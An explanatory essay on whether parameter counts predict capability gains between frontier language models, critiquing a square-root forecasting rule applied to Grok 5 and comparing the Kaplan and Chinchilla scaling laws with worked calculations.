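# Does parameter count predict how much better the next frontier AI model will be?

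## What is a parameter count, and why forecast from it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how it is likely to continue. The network consists of layers of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and training adjusts them until the output is good. The number of parameters is the model's size. For several years, developers put this number near the top of their announcements, and people who forecast the next frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) often still start from it. They reason that if the next model has five times as many parameters as the current one, they can estimate from that ratio how much better it should be.

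### Parameters, tokens and loss

A layer that links each of 1,000 inputs to each of 4,000 outputs has about 4 million parameters, one for each link. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates a transformer's parameter count as roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. The width is how many numbers represent each piece of text inside the network. OpenAI's GPT-2 has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so the estimate is 12 × 48 × 1,600², or 1.47 billion, close to the 1.5 billion that OpenAI announced. The formula leaves out the embeddings, a lookup table that turns each vocabulary entry into numbers. Some researchers count them and some don't, but in a large model they are a small part of the total.

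Developers measure training text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Kaplan and colleagues used web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which their software split into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The loss is the model's average error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

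Post-training is everything a developer does to the network after pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual order, which is pretraining on public and licensed text followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide further changes to the parameters. Post-training changes the values of the parameters but ordinarily adds no new ones, so it can improve a model without changing its parameter count.

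### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the count follows from size and data. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token that passes through the network, which makes two operations. Working out how to change the parameters costs about twice as much again, or four operations. The total is six per parameter per token:

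C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The approximation is good. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations layer by layer for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, they got between 0.99 and 1.10 times what the formula gives. The formula's main omission is the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of text the network handles at once. That computation stays small as long as the text is much shorter, in tokens, than 12 times the network's width.

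Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how that research organisation fills in its database of AI models, adjusts the formula for sparse models by counting only the active parameters, those used to process a given token. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning compute separately from the main figure, so two models with the same entry for training compute may have had very different amounts of post-training.

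Compute depends on the product of N and D, so a forecaster who knows only the parameter count cannot calculate it. For example, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens would need as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter model above.

### What counts as a new generation

A forecast about "the next model" assumes a clear sequence of models, each with its own size. The early GPT series was such a sequence. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of the first GPT, meaning a larger network of the same kind, trained from scratch.

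Version numbers have since become a poor guide to what a developer trained. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, OpenAI did not fully retrain its base model (the network at the end of pretraining) between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. If that is right, GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 were presumably made by further training older networks. The size ratio between two such releases is 1, so a forecast from size alone would predict no gain.

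One network can also have two names. In its system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a release), OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model in a setting that uses more parallel computation for each answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately in some cases because it judged that the setting could materially change the risks. So the same model can perform differently from one product to another.

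Forecasters can rarely tell whether a developer trained a new network for a release, so "generation" has to cover all of a developer's successive flagship releases. This loose definition builds some error into any rule that uses only size.

### A scale for capability

Measuring how much better one model is than another requires a scale, and a single benchmark makes a poor one. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, so it can't distinguish between models that all score close to zero or all get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) describes how the index addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one score per model.

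The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. They determine the score that a model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

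| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit all the observed scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to a common scale. Suppose models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another. B's two scores show how the benchmarks compare in difficulty, so A and C can be placed on the same scale even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index. Its published ECI is the middle of a range of plausible values, and Epoch AI reports it with a 90% interval.

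The index is fitted without any information about size, compute or release date, which makes it useful for checking forecasts from size. However, when a developer discloses little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It warns that analyses of how benchmark scores depend on compute should leave those estimates out, because including them would make the argument circular.

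The expected score depends on capability and difficulty only through the gap between them, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each expected score unchanged. So does multiplying them all by ten and dividing the slopes by ten. The benchmark results therefore don't determine the scale's zero or unit, and someone has to choose them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

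Ratios between scores are meaningless for this reason. On the public index, GPT-5's score is 1.15 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. On the paper's scale, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81, a ratio of 1.46. Neither ratio measures how many times better GPT-5 is, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10.

Differences between scores on the index are meaningful and can be compared with each other. Ho and colleagues place OpenAI's o1-mini about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it would stay halfway under any choice of zero and unit. But nobody can use the index to test a forecast that the next model will be "twice as capable" until someone specifies how many points that means.

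Epoch AI noted that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It has a true zero, so doubling it means the tasks are twice as long. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both measures. On the rest, capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

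The index has weaknesses that matter for forecasting. It treats capability as a single quantity, but a model can be stronger at some tasks than others. Claude models do better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their overall scores imply, and several do worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks. Scores shift slightly as new results come in, even for models whose own results haven't changed. A gap of a point or two between models deserves little weight, though the gaps between GPT-4 and GPT-5 are far larger.

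### How size became the headline number

Parameter count is convenient because it is a single number with an obvious unit, so anyone can calculate how many times larger one model is than another. Data quality has no agreed unit, and no single number measures the skill that goes into post-training.

Developers also used to publish parameter counts. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 gave the model's parameter count and said it was more than 10 times that of its predecessor. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described GPT-3 as the largest known dense language model, over 100 times the size of GPT-2. It also reproduced a chart from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in which average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with parameter count. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a workshop on GPT-3, records one participant's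 remark that the growth of capability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics".

Training data and compute also grew with each generation. GPT-2 had more than 10 times the parameters and more than 10 times the training data of the first GPT, and the training text grew from 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to 570 for GPT-3. By the formula above, compute rose by more than either parameters or data. Because all three rose together, we can't tell from these two steps which increase produced the gain. The chart of GPT-3 models at different sizes is better evidence because it compares models within one family, but a forecast across generations has no such control.

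For a short time after GPT-3, outsiders could infer most of what they needed to know about a training run from its parameter count. In Hoffmann and colleagues' list of the largest dense models of the period, GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had each trained on 300 billion tokens and Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion, while their sizes ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters. Because the token counts were so similar, training compute was nearly proportional to parameter count. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that the field kept training larger models because it expected them to perform better.

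Neither condition lasted. Their own 70-billion-parameter model used more than four times as many tokens as GPT-3, and once developers began to vary the data that much, size was no longer a reliable proxy for compute. The year after, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, describes the documentation of later models as a fragmented mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages. Epoch AI bases its estimate of GPT-4's training compute on second-hand reporting and grades it "speculative". That grade means a 90% interval extending a factor of 31 in each direction, so the top of the range is nearly a thousand times the bottom.

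A forecaster who starts from parameter counts today often has to use a number that the developer never confirmed. It's still worth asking how well the size ratio of two successive models would, by itself, predict the capability gain if the counts were right, because a rule that fails with accurate counts won't do better with rumoured ones. Here, the size ratio is the new model's parameter count divided by the old one's, and the capability gain is the new model's score minus the old one's, in ECI points.

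## What does the square-root rule claim?

The square-root rule takes the size ratio of two models, multiplies it by a number for how much better the new training data is, and takes the square root:

capability ratio = √(parameter ratio × data-quality multiplier)

Under this rule, quadrupling either a model's parameter count or the quality of its data, while keeping the other the same, doubles its capability.

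No published source appears to set out the whole rule, so it has no author who could defend it. Its parts do have sources, and anyone can combine them to make the argument.

### Where the parts come from

A size ratio often comes from an executive's remark. On 14 November 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, compared with 3 trillion for the model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4. He also said that Grok 5 would have "a much higher intelligence density per gigabyte" and suggested that its training data had improved (The Singju Post, *Fireside Chat Elon Musk at Ron Baron's 32nd Baron Investment Conference Transcript*, 2025). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* (2025) reported that xAI intended to use "higher-quality datasets". Musk gave no figures for the density or the data.

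The square root has a precedent in a score devised by Alan D. Thompson, an independent analyst who keeps a table of more than 800 AI models. His ALScore is:

ALScore = √(parameters × tokens) ÷ 300

Parameters and tokens are both counted in billions. Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its score is √(70 × 2,000) ÷ 300, or 1.2, which matches Thompson's figure. He lists Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, at 2.2. He gives GPT-4 a score of 14.9 based on his estimate of 1 trillion parameters, which implies about 20 trillion tokens. OpenAI has not confirmed the parameter count or the token count.

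Dividing one model's ALScore by another's cancels the 300 and leaves the square root of (parameter ratio × token ratio). The square-root rule replaces the token ratio with a data-quality multiplier. A developer can count tokens but has no comparable way to measure quality. The closest measure in use may be ALQual, a dataset rating that Thompson (2025), in *What's in Grok?*, applied when estimating what xAI had trained Grok 3 on. He calls the rating subjective, and his ALScore does not include it.

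### From Grok 4 to Grok 5

Grok 5 is 6 ÷ 3 = 2 times the size of Grok 4. If the new data is also twice as good, then under the rule Grok 5 should be √(2 × 2) = 2.0 times as capable. But the data-quality multiplier of 2 is a guess, and nothing Musk said favours it over the other values in this table.

| Data-quality multiplier | Capability ratio | Capability per parameter, relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
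| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

The size ratio contributes the same factor of 1.41 to every row, so the rows differ only because of the multiplier. Two forecasters who agree on the parameter counts can therefore get results that differ by a factor of two, and neither has a measurement to settle the disagreement.

The last column divides the capability ratio by the size ratio. This is the rule's closest equivalent to Musk's intelligence per gigabyte, provided that both models store each parameter in the same number of bits. In the forecast of 2.0, capability per parameter does not change. A 50% rise would require a multiplier of 4.5, which would make Grok 5 three times as capable. Taken literally, Musk's "much higher" density implies that a multiplier of 2 is too low, but his phrase is a sales claim and a poor basis for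 choosing 4.5 instead.

The rule also leaves out the amount of training data. A developer can train a network of any size on any number of tokens, so doubling the parameters doesn't require doubling the data. A social media post that IBTimes UK embedded in its article assumed that it does, and concluded that Grok 5 must have trained on double the data. If that guess were right, the ALScore would double even with no improvement in quality, and a quality multiplier of 2 would raise the ratio to 2.83. A forecaster using the square-root rule must either assume that the number of tokens stays the same or count the extra tokens as "quality".

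Even the size ratio depends on the starting model. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, quotes Musk as saying that a later model, Grok 4.2, was "just 0.5t" (half a trillion parameters). A Grok 5 with 6 trillion parameters would be 12 times that size, and a multiplier of 2 would then give a capability ratio of 4.9. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for the 0.5 trillion figure. If the figure is right, changing the starting model changes the forecast by a factor of 2.4, more than the whole range of multipliers in the table does.

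Musk expected to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In August, Anna (2026) reported in *What Is Grok 5?*, an article on the vendor CometAPI's site, that he planned to release it before the end of the year. At that point, nobody outside the company could check the forecast.

### ALScore and training compute

For a dense model, ALScore contains the same information as training compute. With N for the full number of parameters and D for the full number of tokens, the score is:

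ALScore = √(N/10⁹ × D/10⁹) ÷ 300 = √(N × D) ÷ (3 × 10¹¹)

Since C ≈ 6ND, this becomes:

ALScore ≈ √(C/6) ÷ (3 × 10¹¹)

Everything on the right except C is a constant. A larger number has a larger square root, so ALScore ranks dense models in the same order as training compute does. Four models from the early 2020s illustrate this. Chinchilla is the 70-billion-parameter model from Hoffmann and colleagues.

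| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | ALScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.76 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.04 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.26 |

Chinchilla would come last if the models were ranked by parameter count alone. Taking the square root of compute changes the spacing between the models but not their order, and doubling the score takes four times the compute.

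For a sparse model, the result depends on which parameter count the formula uses. Thompson (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active for each token, and 33 trillion training tokens. The model's ALScore is 24.2 with total parameters and 4.2 with active ones. Only the lower score corresponds to training compute. Thompson also offers a converter that calculates a sparse model's dense equivalent as the square root of total × active parameters. Using that count would give a third score.

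Because the score depends only on compute, an outsider can sometimes compare two models without knowing the size of either. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that xAI had not disclosed Grok 3's parameter count or training data when the model came out, but that its pretraining used at least 10 times as much compute as Grok 2's. If active parameters go into the formula, the ratio of the two ALScores is at least √10, or about 3.2. Epoch AI can likewise estimate training compute from the number of chips and the days they ran. It prefers to count operations when it has the details, because the hardware method requires assuming how much of the chips' capacity the developer used.

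### What the rule takes for granted

Saying that Grok 5 will be "twice as capable" assumes that capability has a true zero, which the Epoch Capabilities Index lacks. The best defence is that METR's time horizon has one, so a forecaster can define "twice as capable" as able to complete tasks twice as long. Epoch AI equates each doubling of the time horizon with roughly 5 index points, so the Grok forecast of 2.0 becomes a gain of 5 points, and the forecasts of 1.41 and 2.83 become gains of 2.5 and 7.5 points. These predictions are specific enough to test, but they depend on a definition that the forecaster added, and someone else could choose a different one.

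The main alternative is a scale on which multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for such a scale and guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, adds about 50 IQ points, plausibly 25 to 100. If doubling size and doubling data quality each count as a doubling of effective compute, Grok 5 has four times as much and gains about 30 points, with a range of 15 to 60. The essay concedes that any scale that keeps models in the same order is formally valid. It favours the logarithmic one because a model's chance of passing a given test then follows a symmetrical S-shaped curve.

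An exponent of one half is a claim about AI only if the forecaster fixes the ratio scale for capability beforehand, and the square-root rule doesn't specify one. Suppose that capability in points is a + b × ln C, where C is compute and a and b are constants, so every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. A forecaster can convert the points to a new measure, K = e^(points ÷ 2b), which grows as the square root of compute. Dividing by 3b instead makes K grow as the cube root, even though the models and their test results are the same. METR (2026) faces a similar choice when measuring how much an AI agent gains from more spending on a task. It notes that some gains are roughly logarithmic and others follow a power law, and that the appropriate metric often depends on which pattern holds.

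The rule also treats size and data quality as interchangeable, since doubling either has the same effect on the answer. Parameters and tokens do enter the formula for training compute symmetrically, and better data can plausibly substitute for more data. In a talk published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Ari Morcos described data quality as something that raises the whole learning curve, so that a developer reaches the same performance with less compute. On that view, a multiplier of 2 means that one new token is worth two old ones. Morcos runs a company that curates training data, and his example of a tenfold reduction in compute was an illustration, not a measurement. He also defined quality relative to the tasks the developer wants the model to do. A dataset could then deserve a multiplier of 3 for coding and 1 for medicine, but the rule allows only one number.

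The formula also sets no limit on exchanging parameters for tokens one for one. Thompson gives a ratio of 80,000 training tokens per parameter for LFM2.5-350M, a model released in 2026. With 350 million parameters, that comes to 28 trillion tokens and an ALScore of 0.33. A model with 22 billion parameters and 443 billion tokens gets the same score. It is doubtful that the smaller model, with one sixty-third of the parameters, would match the larger one.

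One justification for the exponent of one half is that the square root of training compute is proportional to the size of the model that the same compute could train at the most efficient ratio of tokens to parameters. Chinchilla's developers trained it on 20 tokens per parameter, which they had found to be about the most efficient use of a fixed amount of compute. At that ratio, the training compute C for a model with N parameters is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², so N is √(C/120). An ALScore of 1 corresponds to about 67 billion parameters. Chinchilla's 1.04 corresponds to 70 billion, its actual size, while GPT-3's 0.76 corresponds to 51 billion, far below its actual 175 billion. *The (local) unit of intelligence is FLOPs*, another essay from the same forum, relies on this relation when it equates 10 times the parameters with roughly 100 times the training compute.

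This makes ALScore a reasonable measure of size corrected for unbalanced training. It does not establish how much capability a doubling of that corrected size adds, or whether the gain is the same from 3 to 6 trillion parameters as from 3 to 6 million. The exponents in published scaling laws are well below one half, although those laws describe loss rather than capability.

Finally, the rule assumes that nothing else changes. It has no term for network design, post-training or the time a model spends working on an answer. A defender can reply that one developer's successive models share staff, code and methods, and that pretraining used to dominate training compute. *The (local) unit of intelligence is FLOPs* puts pretraining's share above 99.9%. But the same essay observes that small, well-tuned models can compete with models at least 10 times their size, so the remaining compute can matter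 a lot.

That estimate also describes an earlier way of building models. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI says it believes OpenAI made GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Musk's description of Grok 5 also conflicts with the assumption. In the answer where he gave the parameter count, he promised native handling of pictures, video and audio, better tool use, and other improvements he declined to describe publicly.

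Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* points out that a developer can use improved algorithms to run more copies of a model at lower cost, or to run it faster, instead of making it more intelligent. A forecaster who counts every improvement in the training method as a gain in capability will therefore overestimate how much more capable the next model will be.

### Why use such a rough rule?

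The rule gets two general points right. First, extra parameters bring diminishing returns when the data stays the same. On the rule's scale, doubling the parameters raises capability by 41%, doubling capability takes four times the parameters, and a tenfold gain takes a hundred times. Second, a forecast needs an explicit assumption about the data. Forecasters who extrapolate from size alone assume a multiplier of 1 for the data, usually without noticing.

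Under the rule, returns don't diminish if a developer improves the data as fast as it enlarges the network. Each time the number of parameters and the quality of the data both double, capability doubles too. Economists call this kind of formula a Cobb–Douglas function with constant returns to scale.

The rule appeals to outsiders because it needs only a parameter count and a guess to produce a forecast. Thompson notes that xAI has published no comprehensive technical account of how it builds Grok, and he dates the wider secrecy among leading developers to about 2023. A forecaster who doesn't know the training compute, the token count or the details of post-training may still have a parameter count that someone mentioned publicly at an event.

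When nobody has stated a model's size, the forecaster must also estimate it. Such estimates can be good, as when Thompson put Grok 3 and Grok 4 at about 3 trillion parameters each before Musk gave the same figure, but their ranges are wide. Thompson means roughly 1 to 3 trillion when he writes 2 trillion, and he cites Epoch AI's allowance of a factor of two in either direction for a similar estimate. If both models' sizes could be off by a factor of two, their ratio could be off by a factor of four. Taking the square root reduces that to a factor of two, so a forecast of 2.0 could still mean anything from no improvement to a fourfold improvement.

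Some of the estimates are also partly circular. Thompson judges a model's size partly by how far its benchmark scores have risen since the previous generation. A forecaster who tests the square-root rule on these estimates will find some agreement between size and capability even if the rule is wrong, because the estimates are partly based on benchmark gains.

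## What do published scaling laws say a larger model gains?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its parameter count, training tokens or training compute. The square-root rule is not based on such measurements. In the best-known fit, doubling both parameters and tokens removes about a fifth of the reducible loss, the part that more parameters and data can remove. The fit does not show how much a lower loss raises benchmark scores.

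### Kaplan's power law

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out embeddings, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When data was ample and training ran almost until the loss stopped falling, the loss depended on size as follows:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

With an exponent of 0.076, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. For large models with limited data, Kaplan and colleagues found a similar law in the number of tokens, with an exponent of 0.095.

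Each law applies only when the other quantity isn't limiting the model's performance. If a developer enlarges the network but keeps the data fixed, the returns shrink. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times as large needs roughly five times the data to avoid a penalty. The square-root rule includes no such penalty.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute, C, between model size and training tokens. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times the tokens. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) note in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that this advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. The advice helps explain why developers kept enlarging their models while training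 on about 300 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with a formula that has become the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss. Adding parameters shrinks only A/N^α, so the loss stays above E + B/D^β however large N becomes.

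The constants in the original paper were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of the training runs from one of the paper's charts and refitted the formula to 240 of them. The original fit had stopped before reaching the best values, and the published exponents were then rounded enough to bias the predictions. The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the re-fit gives about 20, which matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla and the results of their other two methods.

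| Constant | Original, before rounding | Re-fit | Standard error of the re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The two values of B differ by a factor of five, but a change in one constant can offset a change in another. At 100 billion tokens, E and the data term add up to 2.00 with the original constants and 2.01 with the new ones. The two fits' predictions diverge at much larger scales, where a forecaster would want to use them.

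### Why the two laws disagreed

Kaplan's exponent for size is 0.076 and Chinchilla's is about 0.35, but they apply to different quantities. Kaplan's law has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole loss, while Chinchilla's describes only the part above the floor, E. The larger exponent therefore doesn't show that size matters far more in Chinchilla's law.

The re-fitted formula shows how much the floor matters. With unlimited data, doubling a model of 300 million parameters lowers its total loss by 5%, as in Kaplan's law. Doubling a model of 3 trillion parameters lowers it by about 0.26%. Kaplan's law gives 5% in both cases, so a forecaster who extended it to today's sizes would overstate the gain about twentyfold, if the re-fit is right. (The two studies used different text and split it into tokens differently, so the close match at 300 million is partly luck.)

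Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, made a similar check for compute. Kaplan and colleagues had reported that loss falls with compute C as C^−0.057, whereas the Chinchilla formula implies an exponent between 0.155 and 0.178 for the reducible loss. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had trained. They excluded embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues had, and fitted a curve with no term for irreducible loss. The fitted exponent was 0.066 to 0.069, close to Kaplan's figure.

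The disagreement over how to divide compute between model size and training data mattered more in practice, because developers acted on the results. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute as roughly C^0.5, against Kaplan's C^0.73. They attributed the difference to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of training, and Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same long schedule for every model, even in runs that used far fewer tokens.

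Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with over 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first copied Kaplan's set-up and then corrected one feature at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

| Set-up | Exponent a in "best size grows as C^a" |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Counts the last layer's operations | 0.71 |
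| Also shortens the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also lowers the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tunes the training settings for each size, with a constant learning rate after the warm-up | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues did not count the computation in the last layer, which turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This omission makes little difference for a large model, but the last layer accounts for most of the computation in a very small one. Their warm-up, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which is longer than the entire optimal training run for some small models. They also processed about half a million tokens per update, so small models received only a few hundred updates.

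All three choices distorted the results for small models most and made the fitted line too steep. The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed had little effect, and the set-up that reproduced their result didn't lower the learning rate at all.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement with Chinchilla to Kaplan's leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. When they trained five tiny models, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute was 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without. Porian and colleagues attribute a smaller share to how parameters were counted, but they were explaining a larger gap because they started from Kaplan's direct measurement of 0.88, not the 0.73 obtained after correcting for the number of tokens per update. Both teams arrive at Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and training data.

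### Where a square root does occur

The Chinchilla exponent of one half comes from balancing the two reducible terms. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with fixed compute who doubles N must halve D. The loss is lowest when a small percentage increase in N would lower the size term by exactly as much as the matching decrease in D raises the data term:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If we replace D with C/(6N), the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.51 with the re-fitted exponents, close to a square root. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters scales as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Because α and β are nearly equal, this exponent is close to zero. Under the re-fit, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the best ratio by only about 11%.

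The optimal network size grows roughly as the square root of training compute, C, but the loss follows a different exponent. When compute is split optimally between network size and training data, reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^−0.178. Ten times the compute therefore removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute.

A forecaster also can't use the best ratio to infer how much data a model received. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect to run a model many times train a smaller one on far more tokens, because it costs less to use.

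In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues discuss one half as a theoretical exponent for loss. They cite a result that the size term should shrink as 1/N^0.5 for two-layer neural networks, and a bound that keeps the data term from shrinking faster than 1/D^0.5. Transformers have many more layers, and the measured exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, are both well below one half. Hoffmann and colleagues urged future researchers to try to raise these exponents.

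Even these theoretical values wouldn't produce the square-root rule. If both exponents were one half, doubling the parameters and the tokens would divide the reducible loss by √2, or about 1.41. The rule requires a factor of 2, so both exponents would have to equal 1.

### The rule against the formula

Consider a dense model with 3 trillion parameters, Musk's figure for Grok 4, trained on 30 trillion tokens. The token count is an assumption for illustration. With the re-fitted constants, the reducible terms are:

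size term = 482.01 ÷ (3 × 10¹²)^0.3478 = 0.0221

data term = 2085.43 ÷ (3 × 10¹³)^0.3658 = 0.0245

The reducible loss is 0.0466 out of a total loss of 1.864. In the table's square-root rule column, a doubling of tokens counts as a data-quality multiplier of 2.

| Change | Reducible loss | Factor by which it falls | Capability ratio under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0466 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
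| 2 × parameters | 0.0418 | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| 2 × tokens | 0.0411 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| 2 × parameters and 2 × tokens | 0.0363 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| 10 × parameters | 0.0344 | 1.35 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited parameters | 0.0245 | 1.90 | Unlimited |

Doubling the parameters alone lowers the loss by 0.0047, about a tenth of the reducible loss. Doubling both parameters and training tokens removes 22% of the reducible loss and takes four times the compute. Halving the reducible loss would require about seven times as many of both. More parameters alone could never halve it, because the data term makes up more than half of it.

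The rule doesn't fix a scale for capability, so a defender can object that 1.28 and 2.00 measure different things. If capability is proportional to 1/(reducible loss)^2.8, doubling both inputs doubles capability, as the rule says, and doubling the parameters alone multiplies it by 1.35, close to the rule's 1.41.

This defence works only when parameters and data grow together. On the same adjusted scale, ten times the parameters with the same data multiplies capability by 2.3, whereas the rule gives 3.2. Even unlimited parameters would multiply it by only 6. No choice of scale removes that ceiling, because the formula adds separate losses for size and data, while the rule multiplies size by data. The rule is therefore least reliable when a developer increases parameters much faster than data.

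These figures are not a forecast for Grok 5 or any other model. The largest network in the fit had 16 billion parameters, and the example applies the formula to a model nearly 200 times as large, trained on 60 times as many tokens as the longest run in the fit. The constants are also uncertain. The standard error of E alone is 0.03, about two thirds of the example's reducible loss, and the original constants give a reducible loss of 0.083, almost twice the example's.

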